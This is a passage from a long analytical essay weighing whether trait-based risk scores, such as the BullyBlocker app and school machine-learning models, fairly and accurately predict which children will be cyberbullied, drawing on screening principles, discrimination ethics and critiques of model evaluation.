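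The model relied most on pupils' relationships with their teachers, followed by relationships with peers, family closeness, negative feelings, anxiety and parental rejection. Gender, grade, place of birth and parents working away from home ranked lower. Qiu and colleagues welcomed this because schools and families can work on relationships but cannot change a pupil's gender. They suggest that bullies may read anxious behaviour as weakness, and that anxious children may take careless remarks as hostile and find it harder to defend themselves. A school could use this model to try to act before the next year's bullying began.

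The team also cautions that anxiety and depression may result from earlier bullying, in which case the model may partly be identifying children who were already victims. That would still be useful to a school that did not know about them, but it would not allow early help.

Counsellors' limited time strengthens the practical case. The American School Counselor Association recommends one counsellor for every 250 pupils, and US counsellors have long had more pupils than that on average. In the invented school of 1,000 pupils, where 100 will be involved in cyberbullying next year, a counsellor with time for 50 pupils would meet about five of the 100 by choosing at random and about 14 by choosing among flagged pupils. This comparison overstates the score's benefit, because counsellors do not choose at random. They see pupils who come forward or whom teachers send, so the score is useful only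 if it identifies children they would otherwise miss.

### The judgements that adults already make

Teachers and parents already decide which children are vulnerable. A teacher may keep an eye on the new girl who eats alone, or move a quiet boy away from a group she distrusts. She is profiling too, often from the same attributes a formal risk score uses, but she does not write down which ones counted or how much. Defenders of explicit scores say that writing this down is fairer, because other people can then check and correct the judgement.

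BullyBlocker's makers published the weights behind its risk score, so an outsider can question the large weight given to sexual orientation and propose a smaller one. Nobody can in this way examine and adjust a teacher's impression that a certain sort of boy attracts trouble. A fixed formula also gives the same score to two children with the same answers, whereas a teacher may notice distress sooner in pupils she likes.

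Parents overestimate how often their children confide in them, which suggests that informal judgement misses a good deal. To find out whether a score does better, researchers could ask teachers to name the pupils they were worried about, score the same pupils, and check a year later which method had identified more of the victims. Neither the BullyBlocker team nor Qiu and colleagues made that comparison.

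An explicit score also improves only if someone finds out when it was wrong. BullyBlocker has a short survey asking parents how accurate they think the app is. A parent whose child has hidden the bullying may report a correct warning as a false alarm, so corrections based on their answers could make the score worse.

### Fitting the help to the child

Profiles can also be used to tailor help once an adult has started to worry. Silva and colleagues say that parents who discover cyberbullying often struggle to find the right organisation among many, so their app ranks helplines and websites by the factors recorded for the child. An LGBTQ pupil may want to talk to someone who understands homophobic abuse, while a pupil who changed schools last month may mainly need friends there. The team has considered adding disability, religion, immigrant status and whether the child belongs to a minority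 in her own school. Recording minority status within the school would describe her situation better than a fixed list of groups, since a child can belong to the majority in one school and a small minority in the next.

This argument is persuasive, but acting on it does not require a risk score. A school that knows a pupil is new can introduce her to other pupils without estimating her chance of being a victim.

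Tailoring can also reveal something the child has kept private. ASU News' *ASU team takes cyberbullying app public* describes a meeting at which the BullyBlocker team considered using sexual orientation as a factor. Deborah Hall, the team's psychologist, pointed out that some LGBT adolescents would not have come out to the parents using the app. The version published in 2018 nevertheless inferred sexual orientation from the Facebook profile. A parent who found LGBTQ helplines at the top of the list could infer that the app had identified the child as LGBTQ.

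The team's later app avoids this disclosure. *ActionPoint* (Juarez, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that asks for the adolescent's sexual orientation only if the parent knows it. As a result, an adolescent who is not out at home gets a lower score and does not benefit from the tailoring.

### Limits that the advocates set themselves

The BullyBlocker team proposed the app as an aid to parents, not as software that decides what happens to a child. On a crowdfunding page for the project, Silva and colleagues write that it "isn't to replace parenting". The app shows parents totals and a risk number but not the conversations. The team says this protects the adolescent's privacy, since parents would otherwise usually log in to her account or befriend her online and look through everything.

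That protection depends on the parent's restraint, because he has her login details and could read her account at any time. The summary also gives him little to discuss with her, since it does not show what anyone wrote.

ActionPoint gives the adolescent a larger role. She and her parent answer questions separately, compare their answers, and agree on social media rules in a written contract. She can keep some answers confidential, including those about her experiences. Juarez and colleagues cite research in which rules that parents imposed alone tended to be unrelated to cyberbullying, while open conversation and jointly agreed rules were associated with lower risk. But the app still has a Bullying Rank from 0 to 100, now based entirely on the parent's answers about the adolescent's traits and history, not on messages.

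Most of the group's recent work concerns conduct. The project's web page, Loyola University Chicago's *Interdisciplinary Models to Identify and Understand Cyberbullying*, lists studies from 2026 on who plays which role in a hostile conversation and on how aggression spreads between comments. In the second study, the team used more than 32,000 pairs of Instagram comments and found that one cyberbullying comment substantially raised the odds that the next comment would be cyberbullying too. A platform could use this finding to slow a hostile thread without estimating children's personal traits.

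Qiu and colleagues also warn schools that wrong predictions can do harm, that people may not understand a model well enough to give informed consent to its use, and that discussing its predictions with vulnerable pupils may put them under more pressure.

### The tests for medical screening

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. Their ten principles are still the usual starting point for deciding whether to screen a population, meaning to test people who have not asked for help. One principle is that the condition should be an important problem, and the evidence of harm and of children's silence about it is enough to show that cyberbullying is. Three others, and a later addition about the harms of screening, are harder for risk profiles to meet.

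Wilson and Jungner wanted the condition to have a recognisable early stage. Screening for cervical cancer works because abnormal cells appear years before the cancer. Cyberbullying is something that other people do, so a shy girl at a new school does not have an early form of it. The closest equivalent is the incubation stage that Huang and colleagues describe, and adults would see that in the messages rather than in her traits. Advocates could fairly reply that doctors also measure blood pressure, which is a risk factor for strokes and not an early stroke. But doctors act on blood pressure because trials showed that lowering it prevents strokes, and advocates of risk profiles would need similar evidence.

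How broadly researchers define the condition also matters. Qiu and colleagues counted pupils as victims if any of seven kinds of bullying had happened to them once or twice in the year, and 65% of their pupils qualified. With a definition that broad, a school would do better to help everyone than to search for individuals.

The test should also be acceptable to the people who take it. With BullyBlocker, the parent agrees to the test but the adolescent is tested, so the number of parents who install it is weak evidence of whether adolescents accept it. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) cites studies suggesting that parental control apps may fail to protect teenagers and may damage their relationships with their parents. Many of those apps are more intrusive than BullyBlocker, so these findings may not fully apply to it. Letting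 parents and teenagers monitor each other does not remove the difference in power either. When 19 pairs tried an app for reviewing each other's phone use, the parents were comfortable checking their children's apps, but the teenagers were reluctant to check their parents'. The BullyBlocker team can argue that a summary is easier to accept than full access, but only adolescents can confirm this.

There should also be an effective treatment, and for screening it has to work better when it starts early. Otherwise, adults could wait until the child or a friend reported the problem. None of the studies behind BullyBlocker, ActionPoint or the Chinese school model tested the effect of helping children on the basis of their scores. Juarez and colleagues call evaluating ActionPoint's usability and effectiveness their most pressing next step.

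The ten principles of 1968 did not require benefits to outweigh harms. In 2008, Anne Andermann and colleagues reviewed forty years of revisions in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the Genomic Age* and included this requirement, along with informed choice, fair access and evidence that the whole programme works. To test whether a score meets it, researchers would have to assign some schools or families to use the score and others to carry on as before, then compare how much cyberbullying followed and what happened to the children whom the score wrongly flagged. Sending a head teacher a list of names can change how the whole staff treat a child, so it needs far stronger evidence than using the score to rank helplines.

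## The case against scoring children by their traits

Some critics would object to a risk score even if it worked well and helped most of the children it flagged, because it treats a child differently based on how similar children have fared. Others accept that adults may use statistics about groups but think that listing a victim's traits leads adults to the wrong cause. Both groups tend to favour either acting on what people do to each other online or changing the school or platform for everyone.

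### The objection of principle

Philosophers call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a fact about a group in place of information about one of its members. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, gives the example of an employer with twelve good applicants and five interview places. The employer has read that smokers are less productive on average, and so drops the two smokers. The employer need not dislike smokers, and the rule may lead to better hires over many vacancies, though either smoker might have been the most productive applicant. Scholes argues that this may degrade the applicants and that it limits their freedom, although it looks harmless on most accounts of wrongful discrimination.

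She later asked the same question about universities that use students' data to predict who will fail or drop out. The factors can include gender, ethnicity, nationality, part-time study and earlier qualifications, and a student with a high risk score may get anything from an extra phone call to a compulsory bridging course. This is closer to profiling for cyberbullying than hiring is, because the university, like a worried father, is trying to help the person it scores.

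Whether such scoring is wrong depends on what makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. Larry Alexander and Richard Arneson look for hostility or false beliefs about people's worth, and a university can score its students without either. Deborah Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which an offer of extra help is unlikely to do. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen judges discrimination by its consequences and gives extra weight to people who are already worse off. By that standard the scoring may even be good, unless the university uses it to turn students away. Sophia Moreau wants people to be free to make important choices without worrying that others will count a trait such as gender or skin colour against them, and the university's aim is to open up opportunities.

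Moreau's account is harder to reconcile with a cyberbullying score. A boy who knows that BullyBlocker raises the rank of LGBTQ children has a reason to leave the "interested in" field blank, since an honest answer may bring his father's scrutiny. He can no longer decide how to present himself to his friends without considering how an app will score his answer.

In her view, Benjamin Eidelson's account is the one that counts against the universities. On this account, treating people as individuals means recognising that they have partly shaped who they are and that their future choices are their own. A university that sorts students by group membership ignores how each one differs from the rest of the group. But in *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) asks people to show a kind of respect, not to give up generalising, and the dispute is about what that respect requires.

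### Schauer's reply

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that much matters here beyond accuracy. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* he suggests that the common belief that it is wrong to rely on sound but imperfect generalisations "may not even be plausible". He argues that an apparently individual judgement is a generalisation too.

Suppose one university identifies risky students by six characteristics, including gender, nationality and the wealth of the area around their school, while another sets every applicant an entrance examination. A low mark predicts failure only because earlier students with low marks tended to fail. Both methods therefore apply other people's results to a new person, even though the examination seems to be about the applicant, and both make mistakes. On this view, the examination differs only in looking at the applicant more closely. *Differences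 That Make a Difference* similarly treats profiling, whether by intuition or by computer, as a universal feature of human thinking.

Schauer adds that letting experts correct the unfair cases may make matters worse, because experts make mistakes too. Some evidence from schools supports this. Cognitive Tutor, a program for teaching mathematics, takes pupils through its modules in a set order. One study found that 85% of teachers skipped modules or changed the order, and the results suggested that their pupils were worse off.

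Scholes replies with the example of a student called Pat. When Pat sits the examination, somebody considers his own work, but when the university sorts him by six characteristics, it puts him in the high-risk category without considering him as an individual. She also draws on David Edmonds, who argues that people particularly value being judged on their choices, efforts and achievements. Pat's examination reflects some of his effort, unlike his nationality.

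The argument from effort is the stronger of the two. If one of the six characteristics were "missed four seminars this term", the university would still be generalising from other students, but the decision would rest on something Pat had done. So the argument is about the kind of fact that goes into the score. She therefore recommends using more factors that reflect students' choices and efforts, more factors that can change quickly, and more of each student's own record over time. A student rated high-risk on fixed factors would still be high-risk six months later, however hard they had worked.

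By this standard BullyBlocker's trait score does badly. Only two of its ten factors, time online and a combined factor for disciplinary trouble and substance use, measure anything the child does, and together they make up 22% of the weight. About two thirds of the weight is for attributes that don't change, mainly past bullying and sexual orientation. The rest is for moving school or home, which is usually her parents' decision. The half of the rank that counts insults changes from week to week, but it measures other people's behaviour.

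### What a child is owed

Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a less demanding test than Eidelson's. You treat someone as an individual if you use all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available to you. A father could then look at his daughter's score without wronging her, if he also used what he already knew and could easily find out. Asking her how things are going is easy, so a father who confiscated her phone because of her score alone would fail the test.

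Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that this test, which asks whether someone used the information reasonably available to them, cannot explain why it is wrong to fail to treat people as individuals. A woman who ignores what she knows about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she does nothing unethical. Something else has to explain why people are owed this care and cups are not. Some people who should fail the test also pass it. In one of Beeghly's cases, a man sees a gay rights protest from a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. The more sheltered his life has been, the less information was reasonably available to him, and the more easily he passes the test.

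Beeghly breaks Eidelson's account into two conditions. First, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how she has shaped her life through her choices. Second, a judgement about her choices must not be made in a way that belittles her ability to choose. Eidelson's later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, describes the requirement as taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal.

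Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, think that autonomy is the wrong basis for explaining what it means to treat people as individuals, since wrongfully locking someone up disregards her autonomy but need not disregard her individuality. They propose that it means taking notice of people as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. In their main example, a head of admissions discards an application because the name, Muhammad, suggests to him a racial group with a higher crime rate. He does this without learning anything about what the applicant wants or intends.

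That example closely resembles a profile of likely cyberbullies. If a head teacher learns that a boy with a disciplinary record and trouble at home will probably torment someone online, that is a prediction about what the boy will choose to do. He may have done nothing yet, and he may never do it. The objection of principle therefore applies fully, even if the score is accurate.

The argument that universities belittle students' ability to choose when they predict who will drop out applies less well to a profile of likely cyberbullying victims, which predicts what other people will do. A student who drops out usually has some part in the decision, but a child does not decide to be cyberbullied. Saying that a gay pupil is more likely than others to be abused does not belittle his ability to choose, because his classmates choose whether to abuse him.

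The objection to scoring children by their traits applies when an adult acts on the score by reading a child's messages, restricting her accounts or moving her to another class. Those decisions concern how she runs her own life, so how she has handled hostility before is relevant, and she is the best source of evidence about it. Parents are entitled to decide many things for a 13-year-old, as defenders of scoring may reply, but they can listen to her before they decide.

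Schools would also find it hard to keep profiles of likely victims separate from profiles of likely bullies. In the Yixing survey, about one victim in five had also cyberbullied someone. A head teacher who knows this may treat a "likely victim" flag as a reason to suspect the child of bullying.

Beeghly concludes that the complaint about not being treated as an individual is sometimes justified, but that its force comes from deeper objections such as disrespect or harm. In another of the essay's cases, a small child lost in a supermarket asks a stranger in uniform for help because people in uniform usually work there. She has judged the stranger by group and done nothing wrong. A mother does much the same when she has read that new pupils often struggle and asks her son whom he had lunch with. So the objection of principle does not rule out every use of a victim profile, but it does rule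 out using the score in place of the child's own account when adults decide what happens to her.

### Looking for the cause in the victim

The second objection is that a victim profile describes the child at risk rather than the people and conditions that put her at risk. All ten of BullyBlocker's vulnerability factors describe the child or her circumstances, and none describes her classmates, her teachers or the platform. If a girl's parents move her from a school where pupils tormented her to a kinder one, the app adds as many as 2.9 points to her score for the new school, and as many as 2.9 more if the family also moves house. Her rank may rise even though she is in less danger, because the formula doesn't account for what the other pupils are like.

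Sexual orientation shows the problem most clearly. Being gay is associated with victimisation because of how some people treat gay pupils, so the association would shrink or disappear in a school where nobody minded. Munch and Knudsen argue, in a related distinction, that saying a man groped a woman "because he is a man" usually refers to a social structure that lets men do such things unpunished, rather than to his beliefs or intentions. "They bullied him because he is gay" can likewise refer to a school where homophobic abuse carries no penalty. A profile records that the boy is gay but not how his school responds to such abuse.

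Scoring a child by her traits can lead adults to place restrictions on her while the people who insult her give up nothing. Defenders can fairly answer that a risk factor is not an accusation, and that the BullyBlocker team built the app so that parents could support their children. But an adult with a list of the child's attributes will look for something to do, and he cannot change her classmates from home. He can tell her to spend less time online, take down her photographs or dress less conspicuously.

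Universities face the same choice about what to record. Research at one distance-learning institution found that programme and starting trimester were two of the three factors that best separated successful students from unsuccessful ones. A university that recorded only its students' characteristics would ask the students to change without examining its own timetable.

A profile built on vulnerability may also miss many victims. *Leveraging Dignity Theory to Understand Bullying, Cyberbullying, and Children's Rights* (Milosevic, Collier and O'Higgins Norman, 2022) reviews research in which socially skilled children are more aggressive towards peers of similar standing, who threaten their position, than towards children seen as weak. Pupils near the top of the social hierarchy are often both aggressors and targets.

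Milosevic and colleagues invent the case of Lynne, a 17-year-old who is becoming more popular on Instagram. A jealous friend, Sally, holds a sleepover without inviting her and makes small remarks about her make-up to the other girls. Lynne finds out from a photograph, starts to worry over every post and posts less. Apart from her gender, nothing in this case need involve a factor on BullyBlocker's list. The insult count would not help either, because nobody has sent her an insulting message. Milosevic and colleagues point out that the episode does not meet the usual definition of cyberbullying, and that Lynne would probably hate to be called a victim.

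### Acting on conduct instead

Adults and platforms can respond to what someone has sent without considering the target's traits. In the simplest version, a pupil shows a teacher the messages and the teacher deals with the people who wrote them. This needs no software, but it depends on somebody telling an adult, and often nobody does.

Software could find some of the remaining cases by following whole exchanges over time. Huang and colleagues collect several early signs of trouble from earlier research:

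- Hostility that is rising quickly from one post to the next is a more reliable warning than hostility that is merely high.
- People start to address one person as "you" more often before a conversation turns nasty.
- Many accounts arrive in a conversation at once, or accounts start to link communities that had little contact before.

In one cited study, 64% of toxic exchanges became detectable within 24 hours of the first sign that the conversation was going wrong. An early warning of this kind applies to a particular quarrel and lapses when the quarrel ends, whereas a trait score stays with the child.

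Platforms can also direct their response at the person doing the harm. Twitter tried prompting people to reconsider a harmful message before posting it. According to Huang and colleagues, users deleted 9% of the messages and revised 22%. The target doesn't have to do anything, and no one has to know whether she is depressed or gay. The prompt probably works best on people who write in anger. Milosevic's team asked teenage girls about software that would get a friend of the victim to ask the bully to stop, and the girls were sceptical. They said the point of bullying is to hurt, so a bully might be glad to hear that it had worked.

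Most of this evidence also comes from settings unlike a class group chat. Of the 21 public datasets that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 13 came from Twitter, 16 were in English, and about two thirds consisted of isolated posts or comments. A sudden pile-on has no earlier build-up for the software to learn from. Researchers have not agreed on when a heated argument becomes cyberbullying, so any threshold will flag some legitimate criticism.

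### The price of watching

Software has to scan everyone's private messages to find cyberbullying in them. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils who each send 50 messages a day through accounts it can monitor, and 20 of those 50,000 messages are cyberbullying. Suppose also that the software detects 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, which would be a good result for a task this subjective.

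| | Cyberbullying | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 500 | 518 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49,480 | 49,482 |
| Total | 20 | 49,980 | 50,000 |

About one alert in 29 is right, so staff would have to read more than 500 private messages every day, nearly all of them innocent, to find the 18 that are not. Waiting for several warning signs in the same exchange, as Huang and colleagues' approach implies, would reduce false alarms but delay the alert. A trait profile needs a good deal of sensitive information about each child, but it does not require staff to read private messages.

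The mistakes would not be random either. Huang and colleagues report that current models often misclassify words for identities as harmful when the context is innocent. If a girl tells a friend that she thinks she might be gay and the software flags her message, a member of staff reads it. If the school informs parents of every alert, her parents learn about it too. A school that monitors messages has no equivalent of ActionPoint's safeguard against outing a child to her parents, unless it decides in advance what staff may pass on. Monitoring conduct can therefore reveal the attribute that critics of trait scores wanted to keep out of the file. A later section considers whether errors in trait scores also affect some groups more than others.

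The closest existing products look for signs of suicide risk, not cyberbullying. *Edtech and Ethics*, the outline of a research project on British secondary schools, counts nine companies that supply such tools to UK schools. Its literature review found no research on how UK teachers use them to assess a pupil's risk and decide what to do. This is a serious gap, because an alert helps a pupil only through what a teacher does next. A school that extended monitoring to cyberbullying would be relying on a practice that researchers have hardly examined.

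Objecting to trait scores as unfair to individuals is not enough to justify monitoring instead. The least intrusive way to act on conduct is to rely on reports from pupils and prompts to people who are about to post something cruel, but these leave some victims undiscovered. A school has to decide how many undiscovered victims would justify reading everyone's messages. Better software makes that decision easier, but the school still has to make it.

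### Changing the setting for everyone

Milosevic and colleagues would start with the values that make humiliating others seem worthwhile. They define dignity as the worth that every human being is born with and cannot lose. They contrast it with what the conflict specialist Donna Hicks calls "false dignity", the belief that one's worth depends on outside sources such as praise, looks or status. They see bullying as an abuse of rank by people who think they need rank to matter. Likes and follower counts encourage that belief by publicly showing how much attention each person gets.

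One explanation of bullying, drawn partly from the social psychologist Dorte Marie Søndergaard, is that members of any group are anxious about being judged unworthy of belonging. If a few of them agree that somebody else is uncool, they feel safer for a while. When the anxiety grows, the group looks for a target for its contempt. The victim's traits may affect whom the group picks, but the need to pick someone comes from the group. If that is right, protecting one flagged child may only shift the contempt to another, which is a problem for any scheme that treats children one at a time.

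Milosevic and colleagues say they do not want to play down personal responsibility or the known family and peer predictors of bullying. They want schools to teach all pupils about dignity, in lessons that teenagers help design, and they want adults to stop treating winners as worth more than losers.

Milosevic and colleagues also raise objections to their own approach. Dignity is abstract, and lessons about it may sound like preaching. Pupils who live by it while others do not could become easier targets, and some will repeat the right phrases without changing how they behave. A follower of Hobbes would say that people seek power by nature. Milosevic and colleagues answer that human rights law already rests on dignity, that existing efforts have achieved too little, and that nobody will know whether the approach works until schools try it. The last point is a reasonable case for a trial,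 but the article reports no test of such lessons.

Even teaching children about dignity can slip back to correcting the victim. In another example from Milosevic and colleagues, Steven, an insecure 14-year-old, posts a video of himself dancing, and his peers turn it into a mocking meme. The researchers suggest that if children learned about dignity, Steven might have realised that he was seeking other people's approval and decided not to post. They also say that he might have felt safe to be himself, which is surely the better outcome. A programme that mainly taught boys like Steven not to need an audience would have the same fault as a trait profile, because the victim would have to change.

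*Bias in School-Based Risk Prediction* is aimed at school psychologists, who must interpret and act on risk scores with little training in how to spot bias. It covers early warning systems, the AI tools schools use to predict which pupils are at risk, but does not focus on cyberbullying. It describes these systems as spreading rapidly despite weak evidence that they work and growing evidence that they harm pupils from marginalised communities.

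The paper identifies several sources of bias, including skewed training data, models that nobody can inspect, too little checking for fairness, and feedback loops. A feedback loop could easily arise with cyberbullying. Staff watch flagged pupils more closely and so record more incidents involving them. The next version of the model learns from those records and flags similar pupils with more confidence, even if pupils who were watched less closely had just as many incidents.

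The paper recommends that psychologists question the apparent authority of computed scores. It also recommends that they find the points where bias is most likely to affect a decision and interrupt it there. One way to do this might be to talk to a pupil before opening her risk report. Finally, it recommends that they learn to look beyond individual profiles to the conditions that produce them.

For cyberbullying, that last step could use much of the same information without scoring anyone. If an anonymous survey showed that most of the gay pupils who reported abuse were in two classes, the school would have a reason to look at those classes, their teachers and how complaints there are handled, without needing a list of gay pupils. The school would have to take care with very small groups, because answers from the only openly gay pupil in a class could be traced to that pupil. The survey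 would also not show which pupil needs help today, and the culture of a year group takes time to improve, so the school would still need to give bullied pupils a way to reach an adult they trust.

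## Whether the traits predict who will be cyberbullied

Schauer defends profiling only where the generalisations behind it are sound, so whether his defence applies here depends on how well a child's traits predict cyberbullying. The published correlations that BullyBlocker uses are mostly weak. Researchers report better results from models trained on pupils' survey answers, but some of the improvement comes from how they tested the models.

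### How strongly each trait goes with victimisation

The umbrella review by Kasturiratna and colleagues is the broadest source on the correlations. Of its 56 meta-analyses, 39 covered factors that might predict victimisation. For each group of factors, the table gives the median correlation with being cyberbullied, the range of results, and the weight of the nearest equivalent in BullyBlocker.

| Factor | Median correlation | Range | BullyBlocker's weight |
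|---|---|---|---|
| Being older | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Being female | 0.04 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Racial, ethnic or sexual minority | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.20 | 0.02 (race), 0.29 (sexual orientation) |
| Positive psychological traits, including self-esteem | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.12 | Part of internalising problems |
| Internalising problems | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Externalising problems | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.57 | 0.21 |
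| Family support and monitoring | −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.01 | None |
| Unfavourable home, such as maltreatment | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | None |
| Poor school climate or safety | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 | None |
| Peer factors, including traditional bullying | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.42 (past bullying) |
| Internet use and earlier cyberbullying | 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.87 | 0.17 (internet use) |

In a school of 1,000 pupils where half are girls and 15% of all pupils are cyberbullied, a correlation of 0.04 between being a girl and being cyberbullied means that about 82 girls (16.4%) and 68 boys (13.6%) are victims. A teacher who watched only the girls would miss nearly half the victims, and about five in six of the girls she watched would not be victims.

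Past bullying is a better predictor. If a fifth of pupils have been bullied in person, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 33% of them are also cyberbullied, against about 11% of the others. Even so, about two in three pupils with a history of bullying are not cyberbullied.

The ranges are wide enough to reverse a conclusion, such as whether girls or boys are at greater risk. With the lowest figure for being female, −0.14, about 10% of the girls and 20% of the boys in this school would be victims. With the highest, 0.27, about 25% of the girls and 5% of the boys would be. Part of the spread is probably because Kasturiratna and colleagues include sextortion (threats to release sexual images) and online abuse by dating partners, and because some of the meta-analyses cover adults.

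Most of BullyBlocker's weights are higher than these medians. Its weight for gender is three times the review's median, and its weight for internalising problems is nearly twice the median. Its weight for sexual orientation is above even the review's highest figure for minority status, but the review groups sexual minorities with racial and ethnic ones, which could hide a stronger link for one of them. The app leaves out a hostile home, which has a median correlation about five times that for gender, and a badly run school, which has one about three times that for gender.

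The true correlations may be lower still. Thirty of the 56 meta-analyses did not assess the quality of the studies they combined, and 26 did not search widely enough, which can mean not looking for unpublished work. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no link, so a meta-analysis that searches only journals tends to overstate the links.

### What comes before victimisation and what follows it

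The umbrella review lists internalising problems, such as depression and anxiety, as both predictors and consequences of victimisation. The median correlation with victimisation is 0.15 for internalising problems as predictors, and 0.24 for internalising and other emotional problems as consequences. To tell predictors from consequences, researchers have to question the same pupils at least twice.

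*Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization in Youth* (Marciano, Schulz and Camerini, 2020) combined 56 studies that followed the same pupils over time. In these studies, depression and anxiety both preceded and followed victimisation, and heavier internet use preceded it. Bullying in person predicted later bullying online, and vice versa. Marciano and colleagues sometimes call these links causes, but the studies show only which came first.

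Victimisation was also only weakly associated with later mental health symptoms in a meta-analysis of 27 longitudinal studies with 13,497 children aged 8 to 19, summarised in Education Research Report (2025).

Few studies follow pupils for long. *Cyberbullying perpetration and victimization among children and adolescents*, a systematic review of 76 longitudinal studies, found that most of them surveyed middle-school pupils twice, 6 or 12 months apart. Studies of that length cannot show whether a trait recorded at 11 predicts the same child's risk of being cyberbullied at 15, which matters if a risk score is kept on file.

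A longer Swiss study, *Adolescent Cyberbullying and Cyber Victimization* (2025), began with 2,052 pupils in the canton of Ticino and questioned them six times between 2017 and 2021. Pupils who rated communication with their parents highly were less likely to become victims, and those who saw more violent media were more likely to. The researchers had expected siblings to raise the risk, but pupils with siblings were less likely to be victims. BullyBlocker's weight for a new school is also a sensible guess, and it too could be wrong about whether the trait raises or lowers the risk.

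Children also move between roles. In *A latent transition analysis of traditional bullying and cyberbullying among Chinese adolescents* (2026), older victims were less likely than younger ones to remain purely victims, so a "likely victim" label may be out of date by the following year.

### How a model learns from a survey

Suppose a research team has questionnaires from 4,000 pupils, each with 26 answers about the pupil's life and one about cyberbullying. The team sets aside a quarter of the pupils as a test set and uses a program to find patterns in the rest, the training set. Logistic regression, the oldest of the common methods, gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability of cyberbullying.

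A decision tree instead sorts pupils by a chain of questions, such as whether anyone has bullied the pupil at school and, if so, whether she is lonely. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple sum misses, for example if loneliness mattered only for pupils who had been bullied at school. The team then runs the finished model on the test set and compares its predictions with what those pupils reported.

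Researchers often use the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a model separates victims from other pupils. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who is not a victim, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the school of 1,000 described above, gender alone would give an AUC of 0.53.

### Accuracy compared with guessing

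Many papers put the most emphasis on accuracy, the share of pupils the model classifies correctly. Accuracy can mislead badly when most pupils are not victims. *Predicting cyberbullying victimisation in emerging markets and developing countries* (Vieira Braga and Tyrrell, 2025) used a World Health Organization school survey from Argentina, Bolivia, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Its sample had 1,048 pupils aged 13 to 17 from each country, 4,192 in all, of whom 16.4% reported being cyberbullied.

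Vieira Braga and Tyrrell report that their logistic regression classified 84.1% of the pupils correctly, but also that calling nobody a victim would have been right for about 83.6%. By their figures, the regression found only 15% of the victims, or about 103 out of 688, and wrongly flagged about 84 other pupils.

*Personality Traits and Aggression as Explanatory Variables of Cyberbullying in Spanish Preadolescents* has the same weakness. Its personality model classified 77.8% of cases of victimisation correctly, and its aggression model 89.4%. But personality accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who was a victim, and aggression for about 2%. Models that explain so little can be this accurate only if the same prediction is right for most pupils.

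The same caution applies to predicting who bullies. *Unveiling Roots of Chinese Adolescent Cyberbullying Through Explainable Machine Learning Approach* (2026) used questionnaires from 2,286 adolescents aged 11 to 16. A random forest correctly classified 87.35% of the pupils whose data was not used in training, and boosted trees 85.95%. The strongest predictors were psychological abuse in childhood, bad experiences with peers and being cyberbullied.

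Whether 87% accuracy is good depends on how many of these pupils had cyberbullied someone. In the World Health Organization's 2021–22 survey, 12% of adolescents said they had. At that rate, predicting that none of the pupils had would be right 88% of the time. If a third of the pupils had cyberbullied someone, 87% would be impressive.

A model can be less accurate than a rule that labels nobody a victim and still be useful, because finding more victims usually means raising more false alarms. Low, Monsen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting bullying victimization among adolescents using the risk and protective factor framework*, trained boosted trees on 345,506 pupils in Utah, who had answered 135 questions in surveys from 2009 to 2021. The model was right 70% of the time. If fewer than 30% of the pupils were victims, labelling nobody a victim would have been right more often, but it would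 not have found any of the victims.

The ranking of factors in Utah also differs from the umbrella review's. Low and colleagues found that an early start to drinking was the strongest predictor of being bullied online. They also found that pupils in younger grades were more likely to be victims, in person or online, whereas most of the meta-analyses found a higher risk of cyberbullying among older adolescents.

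The largest of these studies, *Detecting the risk of bullying victimization among adolescents* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), compared six algorithms on more than 410,000 Chinese students, using 40 factors to detect both traditional and online victimisation. Random forests and a form of boosting did about equally well and beat the other four, including logistic regression. Mental illness, physical illness and unhealthy living conditions mattered most. A sample this large makes the ranking of algorithms stable, but the ranking does not show how many flagged pupils would turn out to be victims.

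### Near-copies in the test set

Many teams balance their data before training, because a model learns little about a group with few cases. They may duplicate pupils from the smaller group or add invented ones who resemble them. This is harmless if they do it only to the training set. If they do it before setting aside the test set, copies of the same pupil can end up in both sets, and the model can then score well because it was trained on some of the pupils it is tested on.

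This may explain a striking result from Qiu and colleagues, who followed 2,767 Chinese pupils for a year and reported an AUC of 0.86 for boosted trees and 0.67 for logistic regression. In their sample, 1,786 pupils reported being bullied and 981 did not. The team evened out the groups with SMOTE, a method that invents a pupil by blending a real pupil's answers with those of another who answered similarly. Making the groups equal takes 805 invented pupils, about 45% of the enlarged "not bullied" group. The paper describes this step before it describes dividing the data into training and test sets.

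The published results suggest that the team did work in that order. The share of victims among the pupils in a model's test can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and sensitivity. For the boosted trees (80% accuracy, 78% precision and 81% sensitivity), it is about 49%, close to the even split that SMOTE creates. For the logistic regression (67%, 69% and 89%), it is 65%, the same as in the real sample.

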